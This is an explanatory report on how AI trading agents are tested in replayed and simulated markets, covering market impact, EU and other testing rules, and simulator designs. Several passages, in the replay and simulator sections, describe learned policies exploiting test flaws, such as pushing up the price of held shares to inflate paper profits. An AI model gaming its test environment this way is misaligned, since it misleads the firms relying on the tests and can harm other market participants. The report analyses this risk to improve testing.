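# Testing AI trading agents in simulated markets, and what carries over from financial stress tests

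## What is market impact, and why does testing on past data miss it?

Market impact is the price change that a trader's own orders cause, compared with what would have happened without them. A fund that buys many shares in one company pushes the price up as it buys, so it pays more than the price when it decided to buy.

Impact makes trading programs hard to test. The usual test is to run the program on recorded market data and see how much money it would have made. But the recorded prices formed without the program's orders and don't change in response to them. This hardly matters for a program that trades ten shares at a time, but it can make the test badly wrong for one that trades a million. The alternative is to run the program in an artificial market where other participants react to it, but that test is only as good as their reactions are realistic.

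The problem is worse for AI trading agents, because a program that learns from its test environment can learn to rely on that environment's flaws. Some of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts. The others are large language models that read instructions and market data as text and place orders through a broker's software.

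### How one order moves the price

Most modern exchanges run on a limit order book, a list of the buy and sell orders waiting at each price. A trader who can wait posts a limit order, which names the worst price they will accept and stays in the book until someone trades against it or the trader cancels it. A trader in a hurry sends a market order, which takes the best prices available. The exchange fills the best-priced waiting orders first and, where prices are equal, the oldest.

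Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, give a small example of a book:

| Shares wanted | Bid price | Ask price | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | $585.33 | $585.94 | 200 |
| 18 | $585.32 | $585.98 | 200 |
| 150 | $585.10 | $586.10 | 200 |
| 5 | $585.05 | $586.89 | 300 |
| 300 | $585.01 | $586.95 | 50 |

The midprice, halfway between the best bid and the best ask, is $585.635. Suppose a market order to buy 300 shares arrives. It takes all 200 shares at $585.94 and then 100 of the shares at $585.98. The best ask is now $585.98, so the midprice has risen by two cents, or about 0.3 basis points (a basis point, or bp, is one hundredth of one percent).

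Suppose the order had been to sell 300 shares instead. Buyers are bidding for only 18 shares at the best bid and another 18 just below it. The sell order clears four price levels and stops partway through the fifth, at $585.01. The midprice falls by 16 cents, or 2.7 bp, eight times the move the buy order caused. The two orders are the same size, and the whole difference comes from the other orders waiting in the book.

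Other traders then react to the purchase in ways this arithmetic doesn't capture. Some may take it as a sign that the buyer knows something and raise their own prices. Others may see a chance to sell at a better price and place new sell orders that refill the gap. So impact has a mechanical part, from the orders the trade removed from the book, and a reactive part, from other traders changing their behaviour.

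Farmer and Zamani, in *Mechanical vs. informational components of price impact*, measured the mechanical part using order records for three heavily traded shares on the London Stock Exchange from 2000 to 2002. The same starting order book and the same sequence of orders always produce the same prices, so they could delete one market order from the record, leave every later order unchanged, and recompute the prices. The difference between the real price and the recomputed price is the mechanical impact of the deleted order. They called the rest of the price move informational.

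At the moment of the trade, the impact was entirely mechanical. On average, this part then faded to zero, while the informational part grew and levelled off at about twice the size of the initial mechanical jump. So almost all of a trade's lasting impact comes from what other people do afterwards. But Farmer and Zamani acknowledge that the informational part is whatever is left after subtracting the mechanical part, so it includes orders that would have come anyway. If ten funds buy on the same news, the first fund's order did not cause the other nine. The part caused by reactions to the trade may therefore be smaller than their figure.

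### How far a large order moves the price

Large investors usually split a big trade, such as buying two million shares, into many small orders that they send over hours or days. The whole trade is called a metaorder, and the small orders are its child orders. The participation rate is the metaorder's share of all trading in the market while it is being carried out. For example, if a fund's metaorder equals 1% of the day's volume, and the fund completes it over a period that accounts for a tenth of that volume, its participation rate is 10%.

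The impact of a metaorder is the difference between the actual price and the price that would have prevailed had the fund stayed out. Balch and colleagues point out that no experiment in a real market can recover that second price. Researchers therefore estimate impact using averages. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), a study of Tokyo Stock Exchange data, takes the price change from just before the first child order to just after the last, counts a move in the trader's direction as positive, and averages over many metaorders of the same size. Averaging cancels out unrelated price moves but not moves that the trader correctly foresaw, so some of the measured impact may be due to skill or shared news.

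The averages follow a simple pattern, the square-root law, for which researchers have found strong empirical support:

I = Y × σ × (Q/V)^0.5

Here I is the average impact, Q is the size of the metaorder, and V is the market's total daily trading volume. σ is the daily volatility, the typical size of the price's movement over one day. Y is a constant without units that researchers estimate from data. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) treats a value close to 0.5 as realistic, though it is a little higher or lower for some shares.

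For a share with a daily volatility of 200 bp, an order for 1% of the daily volume has an impact of 0.5 × 200 × √0.01 = 10 bp. An order four times as large, for 4% of the daily volume, has an impact of 0.5 × 200 × √0.04 = 20 bp, which is only twice as much.

The total cost still grows faster than the order, because a larger order has a higher impact on the price of more shares. The price also rises along a square-root curve during the metaorder, according to *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026). On such a curve, the average impact over all the shares is two-thirds of the final impact. If $1 billion of the stock trades each day, the 1% order is worth $10 million and its impact costs about 6.7 bp on average, or roughly $6,700. The 4% order is worth $40 million and its impact costs about 13.3 bp on average, or roughly $53,000, which is eight times the cost for four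 times as many shares.

The formula doesn't include how long the trade takes, so the predicted impact is 10 bp whether the fund buys its 1% in an hour or over the whole day. Buying faster raises the participation rate but shortens the trading time, and the two effects offset each other.

After the last child order is done, the price on average drifts part of the way back, which is called relaxation. If a fund's buying pushed a price up by 10 bp, some of that rise would typically disappear after the fund stopped buying.

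*The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) reports many theories of why the square-root law holds, but no consensus. One theory derives the right size of impact from ordinary price volatility, but according to the 2026 paper on Bonart's interpretation, nothing in the derivation explains why the price should move in the direction of the order. Because there is no agreed mechanism to copy into an artificial market, the law can be used to check a finished simulator but gives little guidance on how to build one.

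### Replaying the past, or simulating the other traders

Testing on recorded data is called backtesting or market replay. In the crudest form, the program trades any quantity at the last recorded price. A better version runs the recorded orders through a working copy of the exchange's matching software and inserts the program's own orders among them, so that a big order uses up price levels.

Market replay still holds all the other orders fixed when it adds one, just as Farmer and Zamani did when they removed one in the London experiment. It should therefore reproduce the mechanical part of impact, which fades, but miss the reactive part, which lasts.

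Balch and colleagues saw something close to this. They used ABIDES, an open-source market simulator, to run both kinds of test on the simplest possible strategy, a single large market order. For the replay, they took one hour of recorded orders (86,615 events) and inserted an order for twice the quantity waiting at the best price. They did this 100 times with a buy order and 100 times with a sell order, and compared the midprice in each run with a replay that had no inserted order. The price jumped and then moved back towards its recorded path, returning completely after sell orders but only coming near it, without settling there, after buy orders. In further runs, they varied the order from half to ten times the quantity at the best price, and larger orders caused larger jumps that took longer to fade.

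For the interactive simulation, they replaced the recorded orders with 100 artificial traders, called zero-intelligence agents. Each one chooses at random whether to buy or sell, estimates the share's value from noisy readings, and picks a price that would give it some profit. They then added one order large enough to take everything on offer within 1% of the best price. They ran every simulation twice with identical random numbers, once with the large order and once without, so that any difference between the two runs was caused by the order, a comparison that is impossible in a real market. Across 100 such pairs, the price moved to a new level and stayed there.

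They offer three reasons. The large order thinned out the order book, though that effect should have been brief because these agents cancel their old orders whenever they return to the market. The order also changed how many shares each agent held, which changed how much each would pay for another share. Finally, the agents sometimes accept the current quote when it is close enough to the price they wanted, so a changed quote led to different trades.

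Balch and colleagues found a weakness in each method. A replayed market does not adapt to the strategy, so a learning program may exploit price patterns that would vanish if anyone traded on them. The simulated market does adapt, but nobody knows how realistically. They did not choose between the methods, but noted that a lasting effect fits existing models of impact better.

The two experiments used orders of different sizes, so the fading effect in one and the lasting effect in the other can't be compared directly. The lasting effect also followed from rules that the researchers had written into the agents. It shows that an interactive simulation can produce a lasting impact, which replay can do only by accident, but it doesn't show whether the simulation produces the right amount.

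Researchers still train and test learned policies on replay, and the results can look odd. Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*, trained reinforcement-learning policies to sell a block of Bitcoin over about 50 minutes, using recorded order books in which the policy's sales had no effect on later prices. The block was about as large as all the buy orders visible at the ten best prices. Selling it all at once cost 0.21 basis points on average, selling it in equal slices cost 0.39, and every learned policy did worse than either. Some of that ranking comes from a penalty the researchers placed on late sales. But it is hard to believe that selling such a large block at once would cost so little in a live market, where, as the researchers note, other participants would adjust their quotes. A policy that learned from this test to sell everything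 immediately would be relying on prices not reacting to its sales.

People sometimes call a simulated market a sandbox, in the programmer's sense of a closed space where mistakes do no harm. Financial regulators use the word for a scheme in which a firm tries out a new product on real customers, with real money, under supervision and usually with a limit on the number of customers. The difference matters for market impact. A trading agent in a regulatory sandbox meets real traders, but if the limits keep its orders small, those traders may have very little to react to. A simulated market can take an order of any size, but its simulated traders may not react as real ones would.

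### How much trading AI agents do today

Learned policies are used in professional markets, but mostly as parts of larger systems. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, describes self-learning models that split up large orders for investors and forecast short-term prices for market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day. *AI in Trading* (2026), which draws on discussions between the industry standards body FMSB and its member firms, says the most common use is in smaller modules that predict prices or volumes for a conventional trading system, with people supervising. As far as FMSB's members knew in February 2026, generative AI was not placing trades directly in wholesale markets.

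In a survey that the EU's securities regulator (ESMA) and national authorities carried out in the third quarter of 2025, firms listed 836 uses of AI, but only 10 were in algorithmic trading and 3 in high-frequency trading (ESMA, *AI adoption and trends in securities markets*, 2026). These counts don't measure the volume traded. Nearly two-thirds of the 728 responses came from firms with fewer than 50 staff, and a few big trading firms could trade more than all of them combined. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech from June, Breeden (2026) likewise says that trading firms use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, but the speech cites the FMSB review for this, so it is not independent evidence.

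Private investors have taken up AI agents faster. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents to its trading platform. By 29 September, according to Robinhood (2026), customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents, and the agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account per day, and many are probably look-ups rather than trades, because the tools include sources of market data. Robinhood's wording is therefore safer than that of *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), which calls the uses transactions. Also on 29 September, Robinhood announced a built-in agent that takes no technical skill to set up and, by default, asks the customer to approve each trade. Roberts puts Robinhood's customer base at roughly 29 million and adds that eToro, Public and Coinbase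 also let users connect agents.

One such agent buying $200 of Ford shares has negligible impact on the price, so testing that agent alone on past data would do little harm. But if thousands of agents ran on the same few models and reached the same conclusion on the same morning, their orders would move the price much as a single metaorder does, even though no single investor had decided to place one. The Bank of England is already experimenting with simulations of this, with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and Germany's Bundesbank, to learn which features of an agent's design could lead to herding.

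## What tests must a trading algorithm pass before it goes live today?

A firm in the European Union must test a trading algorithm before using it, but the firm runs the tests itself and chooses most of the methods. No regulator has to approve the algorithm first. The rules are quite detailed about whether the algorithm works properly but much vaguer about how it affects prices.

### What a European firm has to do before launch

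*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6, sets out the duties of trading firms. It fills in the details of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets.

The rules also cover trading that isn't fully automatic. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, ESMA (2026) counts trading as algorithmic whenever a program decides any detail of an order beyond where to send it, such as its timing, price or size, even if a human approves each order before it goes out. The rules don't cover a program that only points out an investment opportunity, as long as no algorithm then carries out the trade. So a firm can use a language model for research without testing it under RTS 6, but it probably has to test a model that fills in the order for a trader to confirm. The firm is also fully responsible for algorithms it buys from others,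 so if it builds its agent on another company's model, it can't leave the testing to that company.

Article 5 covers the method. Before launching or substantially updating an algorithm, a firm needs a clearly defined way of developing and testing it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise the launch. The method has to ensure that the algorithm:

- does not behave in unintended ways;
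- meets the firm's obligations under the regulation;
- follows the rules and systems of the exchanges it trades on;
- does not contribute to disorderly trading, keeps working in stressed markets, and can be switched off if necessary.

Only the fourth item concerns other traders, and Article 5 sets no threshold for it, such as a maximum price move.

Article 6 requires conformance testing, which checks that the algorithm interacts as intended with the exchange's matching rules and correctly processes the data it receives. The test does not check whether the algorithm trades well.

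Under Article 7, firms must check for unintended behaviour, compliance with the regulation and disorderly trading in an environment separate from their live systems. They can build this environment themselves or use one from an exchange, a vendor or the broker that gives them market access. Article 7 doesn't require the other participants in the environment to react to the algorithm, so the text appears to let a firm test for disorderly trading by replaying recorded market data.

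Article 8 requires firms to deploy trading algorithms in a controlled way. Before launch, the firm must set its own limits on how many instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and how many venues it sends orders to. Article 8 sets no minimum period for these limits and doesn't require the firm to record how prices respond while the limits apply, although a limited release is an obvious opportunity to do so.

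### The annual stress test

After an algorithm goes live, Article 10 requires the firm to run a stress test once a year. The firm checks that its systems and controls can cope with twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the past six months, and with twice its highest trading volume over the same period. Article 10 doesn't specify whether "highest" means the busiest second, hour or day. This test has little in common with the stress tests that regulators run on banks or on the whole financial system.

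ESMA interprets this as a test of processing capacity. It considers the message test relatively straightforward and the volume test harder, because a trade has to pass through every stage from the creation of the order to the paperwork afterwards. It therefore asks only for reasonable assurance that the systems could handle the volume.

The Article 10 test checks whether a firm's computers can keep up with doubled volume, and it has to run where it can't affect live trading. A firm could therefore pass without calculating how doubling its trades would affect prices or its trading costs. Suppose that on its busiest day a firm bought 1% of a share's daily volume and moved the price by 10 bp, as in the earlier example of the square-root law. Buying twice as much would move the price by about 14 bp and cost about 2.8 times as much in impact.

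The stress test also covers the firm's safety controls. Article 12 requires a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's waiting orders. Article 15 requires automatic limits on each order's price, value and size and on the number of messages. It also requires a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on. Article 16 requires staff to monitor trading in real time and to receive alerts within five seconds of a problem.

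### What the exchange has to provide

A sister regulation, 2017/584 (RTS 7), sets the rules for exchanges. Its Article 10, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Testing the members' algorithms to avoid disorderly trading conditions*, requires exchanges to have their members certify that they tested each algorithm to avoid disorderly trading, and explain how they tested it. Members must do this before launch and before any substantial update.

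The exchange must also give members a place to test their algorithms. This can be a simulation that reproduces the live market "as realistically as possible", including disorderly conditions, or a set of test symbols, which are dummy securities that members can trade without consequences.

Either of these options satisfies the rule, though they differ greatly. A realistic simulation of a disorderly market would need participants who panic, withdraw their orders or chase the price, while a dummy security may have no traders except the firms running tests.

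The London Stock Exchange relies on members to certify their own algorithms, according to *MIT501* (2025), a guide to its testing services. When a member sends an order with a code that identifies an algorithm as the decision-maker, the exchange takes the code as confirmation that the member has adequately tested the algorithm. The member then has until the end of the next trading day to file a description of the testing. Members may use the exchange's test environment but don't have to, and the exchange does not run conformance tests on their algorithms.

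Members can also check their connections and settings on the exchange's live system by making a few dummy transactions in its 39 test securities. The exchange forbids using these securities for large volumes, so members can't use them to find out what a large order would do.

### Retraining, and other changes to an AI trader

A conventional algorithm changes only when somebody edits it, but a learned policy may change every time the firm trains it on new data, which makes it harder to decide when the firm has to test again.

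According to ESMA, firms must test after any change that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. ESMA says a firm should consider retesting after, for example, retraining a machine-learning component, changing how the algorithm splits up orders, using it on a new type of asset, or replacing an outside provider. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

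A strict reading of this would require new tests every morning for a policy that retrains every night. ESMA warns about this situation, where a firm could argue that each night's change is too small to count. The briefing doesn't give a numerical limit on drift.

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so ESMA applies their existing provisions. It expects supervisors to check how firms consider AI in the yearly self-assessment that RTS 6 requires. RTS 6 also requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. ESMA concludes from this that algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This may be hard for a large neural network, depending on what counts as an explanation. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because its list of high-risk uses, which is reviewed every year, does not include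 AI trading.

The briefing is not binding. ESMA (2026) said in its 26 February announcement that the briefing is meant to help national supervisors apply the existing rules consistently.

### Britain, the United States and India

Britain kept both regulations when it left the EU and has barely changed the parts on testing. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, maintains the current text of RTS 6. In the FCA's *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), Articles 5 to 8 and Article 10 are still dated 1 January 2021. Article 9, on the yearly self-assessment, is dated 23 October 2025, but the new version mostly replaces references to EU law with British ones. This fits National Law Review's *UK Regulators Transfer MiFID Organisational Regulation into Domestic Rulebooks* (2025), which describes technical amendments to governance.

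In its July consultation paper, *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026), the FCA proposed moving the contents of the British version of RTS 7 to a new chapter of its handbook and revoking the original. Comments closed on 16 October, and the FCA aims to publish its final policy in the first half of 2027. The changes it explains in the paper concern what exchanges should do during outages, not how members test algorithms.

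An FCA review of firms that trade with their own money found that most understood their duties under RTS 6, but how well they complied varied significantly, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*.

The United States relies more on limits than on tests. The Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers with access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. Brokers must review these controls regularly, but the rule does not require them to test each algorithm in a simulated market. Regulatory Notice 15-09, which the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, published in 2015, recommends practices for software testing but adds no new legal duties.

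India requires more of its exchanges than Europe does, where an exchange can comply by offering dummy securities for testing. In an April 2018 circular, India's securities regulator, SEBI, told exchanges to provide a simulated market for testing software, including algorithms, in addition to the mock trading sessions they already ran. But the circular set no standard for how the simulated market should respond to a large order, so an exchange could comply without modelling the order's impact well.

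### Two expensive failures

The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight was installing new code on eight servers that split customers' orders into child orders, and a technician missed one server. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a now-abandoned function, so on the eighth server the switch turned that function back on.

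That function was supposed to stop sending child orders once the customer's order was complete. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that kept count and never retested the function, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and no automatic control that compared the growing position with what the firm could afford. Its systems sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff didn't act on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the Market Access Rule.

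Several of today's European requirements target this kind of failure. Testing the installed system, not just the new code, could have revealed the old function. A throttle on repeated executions should have stopped it. ESMA also expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the size of the original order, to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop.

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered the number in the wrong field and created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that was meant to sell it in pieces over the rest of the day. It sold $1.4 billion on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices briefly plunged, most severely in the Nordic countries.

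The trader saw a pop-up with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and he was able to click past it. No control would have rejected the whole basket, according to notices British regulators published in May 2024. The error cost Citigroup about $50 million. The FCA and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined it a total of £61.6 million, and the German regulator fined it about €13 million.

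Conformance testing would probably not have caught this, because the algorithm did what its designers intended with the order it received. The missing control was a hard block, ESMA's term for a limit that a trader can't override. ESMA's briefing grew partly out of a review of such controls after the 2022 Nordic crash. ESMA now expects firms to apply size limits to the original order as well as to each child order. Otherwise, an enormous order can pass the checks once it is split into thousands of small ones that each look normal.

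Both firms moved prices a great deal. The SEC found 37 stocks in which Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. But counting the orders would have been enough to show that they were wrong, without a model of market impact. The existing rules are fairly well suited to errors like these, where an algorithm trades far more than anyone intended. They help much less when an algorithm trades exactly the intended amount and the market reacts badly.

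### An exchange test market with traders that react

For that second kind of problem, a firm needs a test market that responds to its orders. The London Stock Exchange's standard test environment, the Customer Development Service (CDS), copies the live market's structure, trading hours and services. It can also simulate technical faults on a schedule, such as disconnecting members from their main gateway every Friday afternoon so they can practise reconnecting. For selected securities, the exchange generates artificial orders, some of which wait in the book while others trade immediately. This gives members orders to trade against, but the exchange doesn't specify in its guide whether the artificial flow changes when a member trades heavily.

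A trial version, CDS Plus, which the exchange developed with the simulation company Simudyne, was meant to go further by having simulated traders respond to the algorithm under test. The TRADE's *Trading industry taking increasingly quantitative approach to market testing* describes an early-stage trial for member firms with a sample of securities and 12 agent-based models. Some of the simulated traders compare the price with an estimate of the company's value, while others follow trends, exploit price differences or compete on speed.

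Scott Bradley, a sales executive at the exchange, told the magazine that the most realistic way to test a strategy had been to use it in the real market. CDS Plus would let firms test how well an algorithm performs as well as whether it connects properly. He also suggested that investors could use it to compare brokers' algorithms under the same conditions, that firms could rehearse shocks like that of March 2020, and that it could become a "gold standard" for testing under RTS 6.

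It is unclear how much of this happened. The article reports plans but no results. Simudyne's *Agent-Based Simulation in Capital Markets* (2025) states that exchanges in London and Hong Kong have used its simulators in production, but Simudyne is describing its own product. The London exchange's testing guide from February 2025 doesn't mention CDS Plus. None of these accounts compares the impact of orders in the simulator with the impact of similar orders in London, which is the evidence that would matter most here.

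The London Metal Exchange has offered a similar test platform, LMEstage. It uses algorithms to generate orders and can push prices strongly in one direction or flood the market with messages, according to WatersTechnology's *LME Launches Real-Time Test Trading Platform*. This can show whether an algorithm survives a falling market. But if the exchange decides how far the price falls, the test reveals little about how much the algorithm would contribute to a real fall.

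### Does any rule require a measured impact?

None of the European rules described here requires a firm to produce a figure for its algorithm's market impact before launch.

| Duty | Mainly about | Impact figure required? |
|---|---|---|
| Method and authorisation (RTS 6, Article 5) | The firm's systems, plus a general duty not to contribute to disorderly trading | No |
| Conformance testing (RTS 6, Article 6) | The connection to the exchange | No |
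| Controlled deployment (RTS 6, Article 8) | The algorithm's size and reach | No |
| Annual stress test (RTS 6, Article 10) | Processing capacity and controls | No |
| Order controls and risk limits (RTS 6, Article 15) | The size of orders and positions, adjusted for impact | No, though firms need some estimate |
| Certification and test environment (RTS 7, Article 10) | Avoiding disorderly trading | No |
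| Impact checks during trading (ESMA briefing) | Effects on prices | Recommended where feasible, not binding |

Article 15 comes closest among the binding rules. Firms must adjust their market and credit risk limits for "the changing impact of the orders on the relevant market" as prices and liquidity change. This makes sense because the impact of an order depends on how heavily the share trades. In the earlier example of the square-root law, with Y at 0.5 and a daily volatility of 200 bp, a $10 million order moved a share that trades $1 billion a day by 10 bp. The same order would move an equally volatile share that trades $40 million a day by 0.5 × 200 × √0.25 = 50 bp. A firm can hardly adjust its limits for this without estimating impact, but the regulation leaves the method to the firm and sets no maximum.

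ESMA calls it good practice for firms to measure the impact of their orders during the trading session, when feasible, and to update their order limits accordingly. Because this recommendation covers live trading, the first measurement comes after the algorithm has launched.

The current approach is defensible. A supervisor can test a size limit by sending an order that exceeds it. Nobody can check an estimate of price impact this way, because nobody sees what the price would have been without the trade. If an estimate were mandatory, firms might just pick the model that gives the most favorable answer. Size limits also restrain impact without anyone having to measure it.

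The duty not to contribute to disorderly trading is weakly tested, because a firm can certify that its algorithm complies after testing it in a market where prices could not respond to its trades. The recorded Bitcoin market described earlier, where selling a large block at once seemed to cost almost nothing, would apparently be acceptable for this test. The duties also apply to each firm separately, so ten firms running the same learned policy could all pass every test without anyone checking what happens when they sell together.

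## How does a simulated market produce reactions to an agent's orders?

A simulated market reacts to a large order only if the order changes the orders other participants send afterwards. Simulators differ mainly in how they generate those orders. They may use simple programmed traders, a set of order arrival rates, a neural network trained on exchange messages, traders that learned their own strategies, or language models acting as fund managers.

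The same example order works for all five. In the order book shown earlier, the best bid was $585.33 and the best ask was $585.94. Suppose the agent under test sends a market order for 700 shares. It takes the 600 shares on offer at the three lowest ask prices and another 100 at $586.89. The best ask is now $586.89, so the midprice rises 47.5 cents (about 8 bp) to $586.11. This would happen in any simulator with a proper order book, including a replay of recorded data. The simulators differ in what happens next.

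### The parts every simulator needs

The matching engine, a working copy of the exchange's software, holds the order book, fills incoming orders and reports the trades.

ABIDES, the simulator that Balch and colleagues used to compare replay with interactive simulation, keeps a queue of events sorted by time. An event is either a message reaching a participant or a wake-up call a trader has set for itself (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, *ABIDES*, 2019). The program takes the earliest event, moves the clock to that moment, lets the recipient act, and adds any new messages to the queue. It skips the time between events, so it can track time in nanoseconds without simulating each one.

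Messages also take time to arrive. ABIDES delays each message by an amount set for each pair of participants, plus random noise, and can also include the time a trader's calculations take. The 700-share order may therefore reach a book that has changed since the agent last looked. *Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets* (Van Oort, Ratliff-Crain and colleagues, 2022) models 16 American exchanges spread over four data centres in New Jersey. Messages between the real data centres take about 100 microseconds on average, while the fastest trading programs respond in a few microseconds or less, so a trader's location can determine who reacts first.

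ABIDES also gives each trader its own stream of random numbers. If the traders shared one stream, an extra order from the tested agent could use up a number and change the other traders' later choices, which would spoil a comparison of runs with and without the order.

A learned policy usually runs outside the simulator, so the simulator has to pause for each of its decisions. *ABIDES-Gym* (Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues, 2021) provides an interface for this. In its standard execution task, the agent has four hours to buy 20,000 shares. Every ten seconds the simulation pauses, and the agent can send a market order for 50 shares, post a limit order for 50, or do nothing. The agent therefore has 1,440 chances to place the 400 filled orders it needs.

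The agent receives a number called "priceImpact", but it is only the current midprice minus the starting midprice. To find the agent's actual impact, a researcher has to run the simulation again without the agent.

### Hand-written traders

The reference market in ABIDES contains 1,000 noise agents, 102 value agents, 12 momentum agents and some market makers, according to *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Noise agents trade in a random direction at a random time of day. Market makers post orders on both sides of the book at regular intervals. Momentum agents, as *DSLOB* (2022) describes them, also wake at regular intervals and send market orders that follow the recent trend. Value agents arrive at random times and buy if the share looks cheap and sell if it looks expensive.

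Cheap or expensive compared with what? The simulator generates a second price series, the fundamental value, which stands for what the company is really worth. Byrd (2019), in *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation*, gives a simple version:

r(t) = κ × m + (1 − κ) × r(t − 1) + u(t)

Here r is the fundamental value, m is its long-run average, u is a random shock that represents news, and κ is the fraction of the gap to the average that closes at each step. If the average is $585, the current value is $587 and κ is 0.05, the next value is $586.90 plus the shock. No trader knows the true value. Each value agent occasionally gets a noisy reading of it and combines that reading with its previous estimate, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

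After the 700-share order arrives, the market makers wake up and post new orders around the higher price, filling the gap in the book. The momentum agents may treat the jump as a trend and buy, pushing the price up further. The value agents still estimate that the share is worth about $585.65, say, so they sell at $586.11. The noise agents keep trading as before. Whether the price first rises or falls depends on which agents wake up first and how many there are of each type.

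In the longer run, the value agents should pull the price back toward the fundamental value, because that value is fixed in advance and, as Byrd stresses, trading never affects it. This is a substantial assumption, since real traders may raise their estimates of what a share is worth when they notice a large buyer, while a standard ABIDES value agent never does.

Impact can still last if the traders' rules allow it. It lasted in Balch and colleagues' experiment partly because each agent's prices depended on how many shares it already held. In Byrd's example, an agent holds no shares and thinks one is worth $100. It would sell one share for $100.20, even if that means owing it, and would then want $100.30 to sell another. A large purchase leaves many agents in this position, so their asking prices stay higher after the buyer has gone.

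In the earliest ABIDES experiment, Byrd and colleagues had 100 background agents trade on noisy readings of IBM's recorded prices for 30 September 2008, then added an agent that bought once, at 10:00. Larger purchases raised the price more, but oddly the buyer's average profit also grew, from $2,633 for a purchase of 30% of the nearby shares on offer to $12,502 for one of 190%. The agent traded only once, so this must have been a paper profit on shares whose price its own buying had raised. A policy trained to maximize paper profits might learn only to push up the price of the shares it holds.

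### Fitting the traders to data

Someone has to choose the number of traders of each type, how often they arrive and how much they trade. *Efficient Calibration of Multi-Agent Simulation Models from Output Series with Bayesian Optimization* (2021) fits these settings for value agents, noise agents and market makers, along with the average, volatility and reversion speed of the fundamental value, for a total of up to 15 numbers. The method runs the simulator with one set of numbers, compares the output with the target series, and uses the results so far to choose the next set.

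*A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022) fits a simulated market by matching its summary statistics to those of a real one. The most significant parameter was the variance of the fundamental value. After fitting the market, the researchers added a learning agent that sold shares and checked how its presence changed the statistics.

Different combinations of the simulator's fifteen settings can produce similar output. *Calibrating Over-Parametrized Simulation Models* (2021) addresses this problem, and its test on ABIDES used a target that was itself an ABIDES simulation with known settings. With real data, the right settings are unknown and may not exist.

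A market with many momentum and many value agents might have the same everyday volatility as one with few of each, yet respond quite differently to an order for 700 shares. It is hard to tell the two apart from ordinary price data. Some researchers don't fit their models to data at all. In *Scalable Agent-Based Modeling for Complex Financial Market Simulations*, Wheeler and Varner (2023) set their parameters from first principles and still reproduced several, but not all, of the usual stylised facts (statistical regularities found across real markets, such as frequent extreme price moves). If an unfitted model can reproduce some of these facts, reproducing them is weak evidence that the simulated traders react correctly.

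### Order arrival as a set of rates

A simpler approach simulates orders without simulating the traders who place them. The model specifies how often each type of order arrives, and the computer draws random arrivals at those rates.

*LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several such models. In its zero-intelligence model, the rates depend only on an order's distance from the current midprice, not on earlier events. The 700-share purchase raises the midprice by 47.5 cents, so the whole pattern of arriving orders moves up by the same amount. New bids and asks fill the gap in the book. The model doesn't use the old price, so nothing pulls the market back to it. Nothing pushes the price further up either.

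A Hawkes model adds memory by letting each event make others more likely for a while. In its basic form, the rate of buy orders at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ α × e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

The sum runs over all past buy orders, and tᵢ is the time of the i-th one. The base rate μ is how often buy orders arrive when there have been no recent ones. Each buy order raises the rate by α, and β sets how fast this increase fades.

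Suppose μ is 0.5 orders per second, α is 1 and β is 2. If the market has been quiet, the tested agent's purchase raises the rate from 0.5 to 1.5 per second. A second later, the rate is back to about 0.64 unless more buy orders have arrived. On average, the purchase directly triggers α/β = 0.5 further buy orders. Those trigger others in turn, for an average total of one extra buy order. A full model also has formulas like this for sell orders, limit orders and cancellations, with links between them. For example, a purchase can raise the rate of new sell orders, which helps refill the book.

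This basic formula counts orders and ignores their size. One order to buy 700 shares excites the market as much as an order to buy one share, while 700 one-share orders excite it 700 times. A learned policy could exploit this by sending a few very large orders. Researchers can make the effect depend on size, but then they have more to estimate. In the version that Nigmatulin and colleagues tested, the excitation from an order also lasts about a second at most, so child orders sent a minute apart would hardly build on each other.

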